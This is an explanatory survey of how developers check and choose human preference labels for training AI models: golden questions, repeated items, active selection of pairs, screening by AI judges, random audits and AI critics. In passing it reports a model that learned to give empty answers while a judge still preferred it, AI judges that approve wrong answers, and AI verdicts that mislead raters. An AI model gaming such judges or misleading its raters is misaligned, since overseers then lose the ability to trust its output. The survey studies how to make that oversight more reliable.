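A *golden question* is a rating item whose right answer the developer already knows. It can be an answer with a deliberately added error, a correct answer, or a pair in which one answer is clearly better. Developers commonly use them to remove careless raters. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters worked in groups of 500, and each group had to pass 85% of its attention tests before starting the main task. The team also removed more than 350 people who failed multiple checks.

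Removing the worst raters gives the others little reason to do more than pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pay raters so that they choose to work carefully. It uses a *principal-agent model*, a standard tool in economics for when an employer cannot see how hard someone works.

In this model, the company first announces its payment rule. The rater then chooses how hard to work, weighing the expected pay against the extra effort. The company cannot observe this effort, so it estimates it from the rater's answers to n golden questions. If the estimate is above a pass mark, the rater gets a bonus on top of the base pay.

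A diligent rater can fail by bad luck. If effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of this would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But a more accurate test also lets a rater work closer to the pass mark and still expect the bonus. Once raters make this adjustment, the chance of failing falls only in proportion to:

1 / √(n log n)

Liu and colleagues work through a simple case in which each check gives a score that equals the rater's effort on average and has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one more unit of effort costs the rater as much as the bonus is worth. By their formula, a rater who faces 100 checks works 0.17 units above the pass mark and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400 checks, the same effort would reduce failures to 0.04%, but the rater eases off to 0.10 units above the mark and fails 2.1% of the time. Reducing failures to 0.48% would take about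 5,400 checks.

These failures cost the company money because raters in the model dislike risk. A rater who could lose the bonus by chance wants higher pay to accept the job. The company can keep raters working as hard as it wants by raising the pass mark as it adds checks, but it still has to pay them for the remaining risk.

Paying in proportion to the average score shrinks the company's shortfall, compared with observing effort directly, faster. The shortfall falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times as many checks. Liu and colleagues caution that this payment scheme gives the company less clear control over how hard raters work. For a pass-or-fail bonus, they suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

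Real raters rarely know the pass mark or the number of checks, so they probably can't adjust their effort as precisely as the model assumes. The model also treats effort as the same for every item, but a rater who earns a bonus for catching arithmetic mistakes may check the arithmetic carefully and ignore the citations.

The bonus should also not depend simply on the share of golden questions that a rater gets right. If 95% of those questions show a correct AI answer, a rater who approves everything will score 95%. Scoring the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately avoids this.

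### Choosing golden questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their model. The answers should be highly certain, because a careful rater and a guesser look the same on a question that splits opinion evenly. The questions should also have the same format as ordinary items, or raters could recognize them and make an effort only on those.

The researchers find such questions by using a reward model to pick the pairs it predicts most confidently, and suggest that experts then review them. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident 10%.

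Choosing golden questions by a reward model's confidence is a convenient way to find clear questions, but it is poorly suited to measuring how well raters catch hidden errors. If the model has never learned to recognize an invented citation, that error will not make it confident about a pair. It might confidently prefer the wrong answer because that answer is longer or better written, and the golden question would then penalize raters who noticed the mistake. The experts who review the questions would have to catch the incorrect preference.

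The researchers tested their criteria with 90 people on the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. People who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the other pairs. The other 45 saw the same golden questions with an added sentence that said the pair was a check and told them which answer to select.

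| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format as ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But the four-point advantage is small for an experiment of this size and could easily be due to chance. A rater who guessed on both golden questions would pass a quarter of the time.

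The instructed version would also have failed conscientious raters who kept to the original task, because in at least one pair the added sentence was an instruction to select the more harmful answer.

The experiment shows that people who do well on two questions tend to do well on seven similar ones. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the results don't show whether it made anyone work harder.

### Asking the same question twice

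Many preferences have no right answer to check against. The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, but a careful rater may disagree with the expert because their tastes differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an expert would need to inspect to tell careful raters from less careful ones. On three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 labels per rater to make the error reasonably small, even under optimistic assumptions. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company might as well pay the expert to do the labeling.

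They propose repeating some items and checking whether the rater gives the same answer. Suppose a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Coin flips match half the time. Careful judgments match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The overall chance of a match is:

match rate = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

If 90% of the repeats match and δ is zero, the rater was careful on 80% of the pairs. If δ is 0.1, the same match rate means the rater was careful on 89% of them.

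Repeats can be much more efficient than expert checks when tastes vary. Suppose the rater and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing a particular answer in a pair. Even a careful rater then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser. With δ at 0.1, a careful rater matches their own earlier answers 95% of the time. By the paper's formulas for the smallest achievable error, the expert would need to check about 30 times as many pairs as the rater repeats to estimate η equally well.

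The method depends on knowing δ, which probably rises as the two answers become closer in quality. People who slightly preferred one answer in an earlier experiment chose it again only 58.6% of the time. A developer who assumed that δ was zero would infer from this match rate that these people had been careful on just 17% of the pairs. An improving policy produces more near-ties, so its raters could seem to be making less effort even if their effort hasn't changed.

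Repeats also don't reveal errors that a rater misses both times. Someone who approves every answer is perfectly consistent, and so is someone who always picks the longer one. The model doesn't include such raters, because careless people in it choose at random. If the developer paid a bonus for consistency, raters could easily earn it by always choosing the longer answer.

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a similar limitation. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the developer did not intend to ask. Repeated items are better at exposing ratings that don't reflect a real preference. In one public dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

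Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5% of items would provide some of this information at modest cost. The developer should space out the repeats, or raters may remember their first answers.

### Easy tests and questions of taste

A high score on golden questions may mean only that the questions were easy. *Play Favorites* (2025) used attention checks that clearly deserved low ratings, and removed people who repeatedly failed them. Average accuracy on the checks in the final dataset was over 97%, so they can do little to distinguish the remaining raters. Hosking and colleagues' raters nearly always marked down answers to the wrong question but missed many factual errors.

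Raters who recognize the golden questions can also earn the bonus without doing the rest of the work carefully. They may share information about these questions too, because a question that everyone sees stands out when most items go to only a few people. Showing each golden question to only a few raters makes this harder, but the developer then needs many more questions.

The table shows which problems each kind of check can detect.

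| Rater's problem | Easy golden questions | Realistic seeded errors | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves everything | Yes, if some of the answers are bad | Yes | No |
| Works carefully only on obvious tests | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Can't recognize a certain kind of error | No | Yes, if the seeds include it | No |
| Has no stable preference | No | No | Yes |
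| Consistently misreads the instructions | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

A comparison can involve both facts and taste. A rater might notice a wrong date in one answer and still reasonably prefer that answer because it explains the subject better. The developer can ask separately whether either answer contains a factual error and which one the rater prefers. Seeds provide a known answer to the first question, and repeats can test whether answers to the second are stable.

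Raters who pass attention checks can still give unstable judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset of harm ratings that excluded people who failed such checks. When the remaining raters judged two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. In the same data, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a reward model would learn more from the filtered ratings.

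## Choosing which comparisons people should label

A developer with money for 1,000 labels usually has many more than 1,000 pairs of answers to choose from. *Active learning* uses the model in training to help choose which items people label, according to an *acquisition rule*. Some researchers favor pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, while others favor pairs with a large gap in quality. Both groups have found that their approach saves labels, but in one broad comparison an active method did no better overall than random selection. Rules that select uncertain pairs also tend to miss errors the model makes with confidence.

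### One round of active selection

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop of this kind to compare acquisition rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write an answer. An ensemble of small neural networks then estimates the reward of every answer. The average of their estimates is the predicted reward, and the spread is the measure of uncertainty. The acquisition rule picks two of the 30 answers, and a judge labels the better one. The ensemble trains on all the labels so far, and the loop moves on to the next batch of prompts.

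This loop chooses a pair within each prompt, so every prompt gets a label. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with one ready-made pair per prompt and choose which pairs to label. Raters then never see many of the prompts, which saves more work but makes it easier to miss a whole kind of error.

### Three rules that pick different pairs

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference in reward:

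|r(A) − r(B)|

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the pair whose outcome is closest to a coin flip.

Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure. One of its standard rules, *D-optimal design*, tries to shrink the region in which the reward model's true weights probably lie. If p is the predicted chance that answer A wins and v is the variance of the estimated gap, the next pair should have the largest value of:

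p(1 − p) × v

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Let x be the difference in features between two answers, and p the probability that a labeler prefers the first. Each labeled pair adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to an information matrix H, and a larger determinant of H means a smaller region of uncertainty about the weights. A new pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)v, where v = xᵀH⁻¹x. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the labeler is equally likely to prefer either answer but only about 0.01 when the choice is 99% predictable, the survey by Liu and colleagues says that nearly certain comparisons contribute little information. The variance v is large when the answers differ in ways that earlier comparisons did not cover.

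Zhao and Jun combine the two ideas. Their rule subtracts the size of the gap from half the width of the gap's confidence interval. The result is how much that half-width still has to shrink before the interval excludes zero and shows which answer is better.

The table applies all three rules to invented estimates for three pairs, using 95% intervals.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard error | Chance that the first answer wins | D-optimal score | Half-width minus gap |
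|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emails | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52% | 0.010 | 0.29 |
| Two tax answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.082 | 0.58 |
| Two poems | 2.5 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.101 | −0.15 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the emails, although the reward model's estimate that they are almost equally good is already precise. D-optimal design picks the poems because the model's estimate for them is the least certain, even though the first poem is very probably better. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the tax answers, where the model's estimate is uncertain and a few labels could plausibly show which answer is better.

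Another way to avoid wasting labels on known ties is to separate randomness in the rater's choices from uncertainty about which reward model is right. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this by selecting comparisons for their information gain, which is the uncertainty of an ensemble's combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of its individual reward models. If every model gives the first option a 50% chance of being preferred, the pair is a known tie and the gain is zero. If half the models predict 90% and the other half 10%, the combined prediction is also 50%, but a label would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. Zhou and Biyik tested the rule on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

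### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Clear pairs soon need no more labels, so the remaining effort should go to the close ones. They prove that choosing pairs only by the width of the interval can waste a lot of labeling effort.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs of answers, 99 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. By a standard approximation, it takes about 14 independent labels to establish the better answer with 95% confidence when the gap is 1, and about 1,500 when it is 0.1. Asking about all the pairs equally often until the last one is settled would take about 150,000 labels. Dropping each pair once it is settled would take about 2,900, but more than half of those would go to deciding which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better.

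Zhao and Jun tested their rule on existing human labels from a public Anthropic dataset of chatbot comparisons. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a final layer that turned its features into rewards. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually nearly caught up.

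The reward models trained with this rule were also better at picking the best of eight answers to a new prompt, as judged by two larger reward models. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a simulation, pure uncertainty sampling performed much worse than every other method, including random selection. Of the 100 artificial pairs, 40 were close and all differed along much the same feature. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on those 40, which provided little information about the features that distinguished the other 60.

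### The case for large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for pairing a strong answer with a weak one. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's reward uncertainty range and the bottom of the other's. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random rewards from within the ensemble's uncertainty and picks the answer with the highest reward, then draws again and pairs it with the answer with the lowest.

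They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's labels with direct preference optimization, then averaged its scores on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, factual knowledge and chat. They also used each rule's labels to train the model as a reward model, which they tested on a separate benchmark. The table shows gains over the starting model on a 100-point scale.

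| Rule | Pair it picks | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | a probable best and a probable worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest optimistic gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The two large-gap rules produced a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pairs did with 60,000. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match a reward model trained on the complete original dataset.

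DeltaQwen produced the best fine-tuned policy without using any labels. It treats an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Much of its advantage came from the chat benchmark, and it did worse with two other training algorithms. Its success still suggests that fine-tuning benefits from pairing good answers with bad ones, even when the developer learns nothing new from the label.

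### Why the purpose of the labels matters

An obvious comparison teaches a reward model little, because the model has to learn which features people value. The same comparison can still help a policy trained directly on pairs, because the policy learns to imitate the good answer and avoid the bad one.

Near-ties are riskier for direct training because the label doesn't record how close the two answers were. At the start of direct preference optimization, every pair has the same weight in the loss, so a nearly random label changes the policy about as much as an obviously correct one. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the success of their rules to the less noisy signal from larger gaps.

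This doesn't fully explain why DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model. The rule adds uncertainty to the estimated gap, so it tends to choose answers for which the ensemble's estimates are uncertain, and it can draw on 30 models. Random selection also did fairly well for reward models, while DeltaQwen, which uses only two models, did badly. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than large gaps for training reward models.

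The judge in these experiments was an AI model that scored each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Human raters are probably less consistent on near-ties, which would strengthen the case for fine-tuning on pairs with large gaps. For training a reward model, the developer could instead send near-ties to better raters. If a rater's choices follow sigmoid(β × gap), where β is higher for better raters, doubling β provides about four times as much information from a near-tie. When the gap is 3, doubling β from 1 to 2 reduces the information, because even the less able rater nearly always chooses correctly.

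A developer who trains on the current policy's answers may find few pairs that differ greatly in quality, and the differences tend to shrink as the policy improves. Adding answers from weaker models would restore large differences, but raters would then mostly correct mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept generating new answers during training, and AI judges of varying strength labeled them. The active method first picked the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The paper therefore tested a mixture of uncertainty and large gaps, not a preference for near-ties.

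The main measure was the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the answer from the model before this training. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and task, and the active method had the higher average in the other 10. With GPT-5 as the judge on general instructions, random selection reached 54.7% and the active method 49.0%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

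Active selection seemed more useful as protection against failed training runs. When Oh and colleagues selected pairs at random on the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost about 10 to 12 points on standard ability tests under two of the judges. The spread between runs was larger than the average loss, which indicates that some runs collapsed while others were fine. With active selection, the average change was close to zero.

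Active selection did not give the same protection on general instructions. Three combinations of model and judge lost more than nine points on average with random selection, and three did with active selection. Two combinations collapsed under both methods. With so few runs, it is hard to tell whether active selection prevents collapses or its better result on one task was luck.

The active method also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. This is a serious drawback when an AI judge can label more pairs cheaply. It matters less when people do the labeling, since three minutes of computation may cost less than paying an expert to label a batch of answers.

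Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on two sources of prompts and with models no larger than 7 billion parameters. They also had no human raters. The study is good evidence against assuming that active selection will help, but a different selection method might still do so.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe such a rule for a similar setting in *ActiveDPO*. They calculate how each pair would change the policy's weights and pick the pairs whose effects differ most from those of pairs already labeled. They selected 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round. On three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, this generally gave higher rewards than random selection on summarization and question answering.

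The same reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the labels in this experiment and scored the results, so the gains may partly reflect that model's quirks. Lin and colleagues expect the differences between selection methods to shrink on very noisy data and with larger models. Both conditions are likely to hold when people label a strong policy's answers.

### Errors about which the model is confident

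Uncertainty is a useful guide only if a model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied what happens when models are confidently wrong. Their models answered each mathematics problem eight times, and training rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, because training also rewarded confident majorities that were wrong, which made them more common.

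Wang and colleagues then let the training use correct answers for 20% of the problems. Choosing those problems by where the model's answers disagreed most, measured by entropy, worked about as well as choosing them at random. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average test score was 31.5% with entropy, 32.2% with random choice, and 32.7% when they chose the problems where the model gave its answers the lowest probability.

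Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't measure how much damage a wrong label would do. Suppose a model answers an algebra problem eight times, giving the same wrong number seven times and the right one once. On a geometry problem, its eight answers split three, two, two and one, and the right answer is one of those given twice. The geometry problem has higher entropy (1.91 bits compared with 0.54), so a rule that prioritizes high entropy would select it for labeling first.

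Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correction by how much it changes the answers' advantages in GRPO. A correction is worth 5.66 on the algebra problem and 4.81 on the geometry problem. On the algebra problem, the majority label would strongly discourage the model's only right answer.

This value cannot be calculated without the correct answer, so a small network learns to predict it from features such as the model's internal activations and answer length. The complete method, called CARE, reached 37.1% with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.1% for training with every correct answer. Part of the gain came from discarding problems with unreliable majority answers, while the entropy and random methods kept those problems.

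A cleaner test of selection chose problems by the true value of each correction and otherwise treated them as the random method did. It beat random selection by 2.8 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points on an 8-billion-parameter model, but made no difference on the smallest model. Choosing well can therefore help, but the model's uncertainty was a poor basis for choosing.

Even ranking comparisons by the true value of a correction gives no priority to an error that the model always makes. If all eight answers are the same wrong number, their advantages are zero whether the label is right or wrong, so correcting the label appears to have no value. A person could still explain the error or write a better answer.

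Reward models can be confidently wrong. If raters have repeatedly approved invented citations, every network in an ensemble will probably learn to accept them. The networks will then agree with one another, and their low uncertainty will make the wrong judgment look reliable.

Suppose 10,000 pairs include 100 in which the reward model confidently prefers a wrong answer because it is better written. A developer who labels 1,000 random pairs will include about 10 of these, but one who labels the 1,000 pairs with the closest scores will probably include none. If the right and wrong answers are equally well written, the reward model may give them nearly equal scores and the pair may get a label, but thousands of pairs in which both answers are right will be candidates for the same labels.

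A rule that selects comparisons with large predicted reward gaps can find confident mistakes, and a rater who notices one gives the reward model a strong correction. Lin and colleagues think this explains why an older rule based on reward gaps worked well in early rounds of their experiment and badly in later ones. At first, some of the large gaps were in the wrong direction. Once the predictions improved, most were correct, so raters usually just confirmed them.

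D-optimal design and ActiveDPO may find unfamiliar errors if the model represents them differently from correct answers. They won't help if the model represents an invented citation much as it represents a real one. Reserving part of the labeling budget for random pairs therefore gives some protection that no uncertainty rule can, although raters still have to notice the errors.

### Whether win rates could reveal fewer rare failures

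None of these experiments measured rare failures directly. Suppose active selection halves a policy's error rate from 0.2% to 0.1% and changes nothing else. Even if a judge notices every error and otherwise picks at random, the improved policy will win only 50.05% of comparisons with the old one. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require almost 8 million comparisons. The smallest run-to-run variation Oh and colleagues report for any win rate is 0.1 percentage points, twice the 0.05-point gain in this example.

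Letting the judge declare ties would reduce the number of comparisons to about 23,000 if the answers were otherwise equal. But two correct answers usually differ in length or style, so the judge will often prefer one. Those preferences can easily hide the change in errors.

A model's win rate can rise while its answers become useless. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B learned to give shorter and shorter answers to prompts about harmful topics. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet a safety-focused judge rated the model above its starting version more than 70% of the time.

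Average benchmark scores have a similar limitation. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 47% to 61%, compared with 52% for random selection. That is encouraging, but the starting model failed more than half of the test, so the result does not show which rule would find an error that occurs once in 500 answers.

A more sensitive test would use prompts on which earlier versions of the policy failed. If the policy still failed on 40% of 200 such prompts under one rule and 20% under another, the difference would probably not be due to chance. However, the test would cover only failures that people had already found.

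## Screening outputs so that people see the suspicious ones

A developer can make errors more common in what raters see by having a *screening model* score every output and giving people only the suspicious ones to rate. This saves most of the reading, and the errors that raters find were made by the policy, not planted. But nobody reads the outputs that the screen passes, so raters cannot correct the kinds of error it misses. Many AI judges, the obvious choice for a screen, approve wrong answers too readily, and different judges tend to approve the same wrong answers.

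### How a screen raises the error rate

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the screen flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. People then receive 18 wrong answers and about 200 correct ones, or about 218 in all. The share of wrong answers among those they rate rises from 0.2% to about 8%. At three minutes per rating, they need about 11 hours instead of the 500 it would take to rate every answer.

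The higher error rate also makes raters more willing to flag an answer. A rater with d' = 2 who maximizes accuracy would catch 42% of the errors in this queue, or about 8, compared with fewer than one without the screen.

A developer might lower the threshold so that the screen misses fewer errors. The table shows the effects if the screen's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory.

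| Errors the screen flags | Answers people see | Error rate people see | Errors nobody sees | Errors the rater catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39 | 36% | 6 | 11 |
| 90% | 218 | 8% | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 473 | 4% | 1 | 5 |
| 99% | 1,582 | 1.3% | fewer than 1 | 2 |

This rater catches fewer errors when the screen is wider, because the extra correct answers make errors rare again. Real raters adjust less than this. If they caught 80% of errors whatever the error rate, the widest screen would work best. A developer therefore has to measure how raters respond to the error rate before choosing a threshold.

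Seeded errors can offset the dilution, and a screened queue needs far fewer of them. Adding 182 seeds to the 218 answers would bring the error rate to 50%. At that rate, the same rater catches about 15 of the 18 real errors and wrongly flags 32 correct answers. Reaching 50% without a screen would take 9,960 seeds.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the correct answers in the queue are the ones a model flagged as suspicious, and they may look wrong to people too.

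### Errors that never reach a person

In the example with 218 answers, two errors go unflagged. Two in 10,000 is a low rate, but the two are unlikely to be a random sample of the errors. Suppose the 18 flagged errors are wrong dates, which the screen detects, and the other two are invented citations, which it doesn't. Raters can reject an error only if the screen flags it, so the overall catch rate is the screen's rate multiplied by the raters' rate. For invented citations the screen's rate is zero, so the overall rate is also zero, however good the raters are.

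Once training has removed the wrong dates, the screen sends people about 200 answers per batch, all of them correct. A developer who looked only at those answers would conclude that the policy had stopped making mistakes, but it would still be inventing citations at least as often as before.

A reward model that learns only from the flagged answers has the same gap, because its training data contain no invented citations. Its only examples of correct answers are 200 unusual ones that resembled errors. The developer could add the unflagged answers to the training data as approved answers, but this would label the invented citations as good.

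### Auditing the answers that pass

The usual remedy is a *random audit*, in which people also rate a random sample of the unflagged answers. Suppose the developer samples 500 of the 9,782. Each audited answer stands for 9,782 / 500, or about 19.6, unflagged ones:

estimated errors = errors among flagged answers + 19.6 × errors among audited answers

The estimate is right on average but imprecise when few errors get past the screen. If two errors go unflagged, the audit has a 90% chance of finding neither. Even if the audit finds no errors, there could be as many as about 57 among the unflagged answers, at 95% confidence. But if the screen had missed 200 errors, the audit would find about ten of them. An audit of this size can show that the screen misses many errors, but detecting rarer failures requires other statistical methods.

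The same weights can correct the reward model's training data. If each audited answer counts 19.6 times in the loss and each flagged answer counts once, the 718 labels represent the whole stream. The uneven weights reduce precision somewhat, so the 718 labels give about as much precision as 522 random ones. This figure comes from the standard formula for effective sample size, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares.

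Weights also magnify rater mistakes. If raters wrongly flag 2% of the audited answers, those 10 false alarms count as 196 errors, so an expert should confirm every error found in the audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses AI labels, suggests correcting the estimate once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At a measured rate of 0.2%, that threshold is one false alarm in 5,000 correct answers.

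Raters should not know which answers are part of the audit. Only about 0.02% of the unflagged answers contain errors, so a rater who knew that an answer had passed the screen would have good reason to approve it. Mixing the 500 audited answers with the 218 flagged ones lowers the error rate that raters see to about 2.5%. This lower rate makes them less alert to the errors in the flagged answers, which is another reason to add seeds.

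An audit also needs a standard that suits rare errors. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people rechecked a random 20% of an automated verifier's verdicts on proofs. The researchers would accept the verifier's results if people disagreed with at most 20% of those verdicts. That threshold may be adequate for a benchmark that models often fail, but if only 0.2% of answers were wrong, a verifier that approved everything would pass easily.

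### Routing by an AI rater's confidence

The best evidence that people and AI can rate better together comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's Gemini had given to users. Skilled raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers compared these labels with ratings from an AI model and from crowdworkers with no particular skill in fact-checking.

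The AI rater made 50 attempts at rating each sentence. In each attempt, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned about each claim. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62. For the other 280 sentences, they used the crowdworkers' majority vote.

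| Source of the ratings | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 and seeing its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The AI was better than people overall but worse on the sentences it was unsure about. Using people's ratings for those sentences gave a net gain of about 30 correct ratings. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

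Routing by confidence left the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Judging by the published accuracies, the AI misjudged 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were not among the 280 that people rated. Even if people had rated all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### When AI assistance misleads raters

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI rater's output would help people with the uncertain sentences. Nine groups saw different selections, and a tenth worked without help. Each group had about 72 people.

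Search results with selected quotations worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled people. Jain and colleagues had warned participants that the AI's rating could be incorrect, and on these sentences it was wrong about 40% of the time. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored both.

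Practice probably accounts for part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% uses ratings from the first round, while the 91.3% comes from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before. By the final round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing without assistance reached 90.3%. The comparison between the ten groups is more reliable because they worked at the same time.

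In that final round, evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Seeing the full output, with the AI's verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate than having no help. A developer who introduces an assistant should therefore keep some raters unassisted, to find out when the assistant stops being useful.

Even when people notice an AI's mistake, they may not change their own ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, but rarely revised their own ratings. A developer who collects only the final ratings loses much of what the experts noticed.

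### Critics that learn from inserted bugs

A *critic* is a model that describes the problems it finds in an answer, which gives a person something specific to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an influential early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. This model from the GPT-4 family commented on code written by ChatGPT.

Ordinary answers were poor training material for the critic, partly because many contained no serious bug. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in review. The contractors had access to an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

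Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on bugs ChatGPT made itself. This result relies on automatic grading by GPT-4. OpenAI suspected that contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

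The comparison combines two effects, since CriticGPT was used both to select the answers and to critique them. Some contractors may also have accepted critiques that described nonexistent problems. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the first raters had approved many errors that people could recognize once a critique pointed them out.

OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole project and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recommend separate designs for training and for everyday use. A checker that supplies rewards during training should catch as many errors as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. A reviewer for programmers should raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. The researchers want its comments to maximize:

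P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real error saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. The queue of 218 answers has an 8% error rate, so it would not meet that standard. A developer who needs labeled errors to train on could still find the queue well worth reading.

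OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that its Codex agent writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures suggest many comments are useful, but they do not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The writer and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

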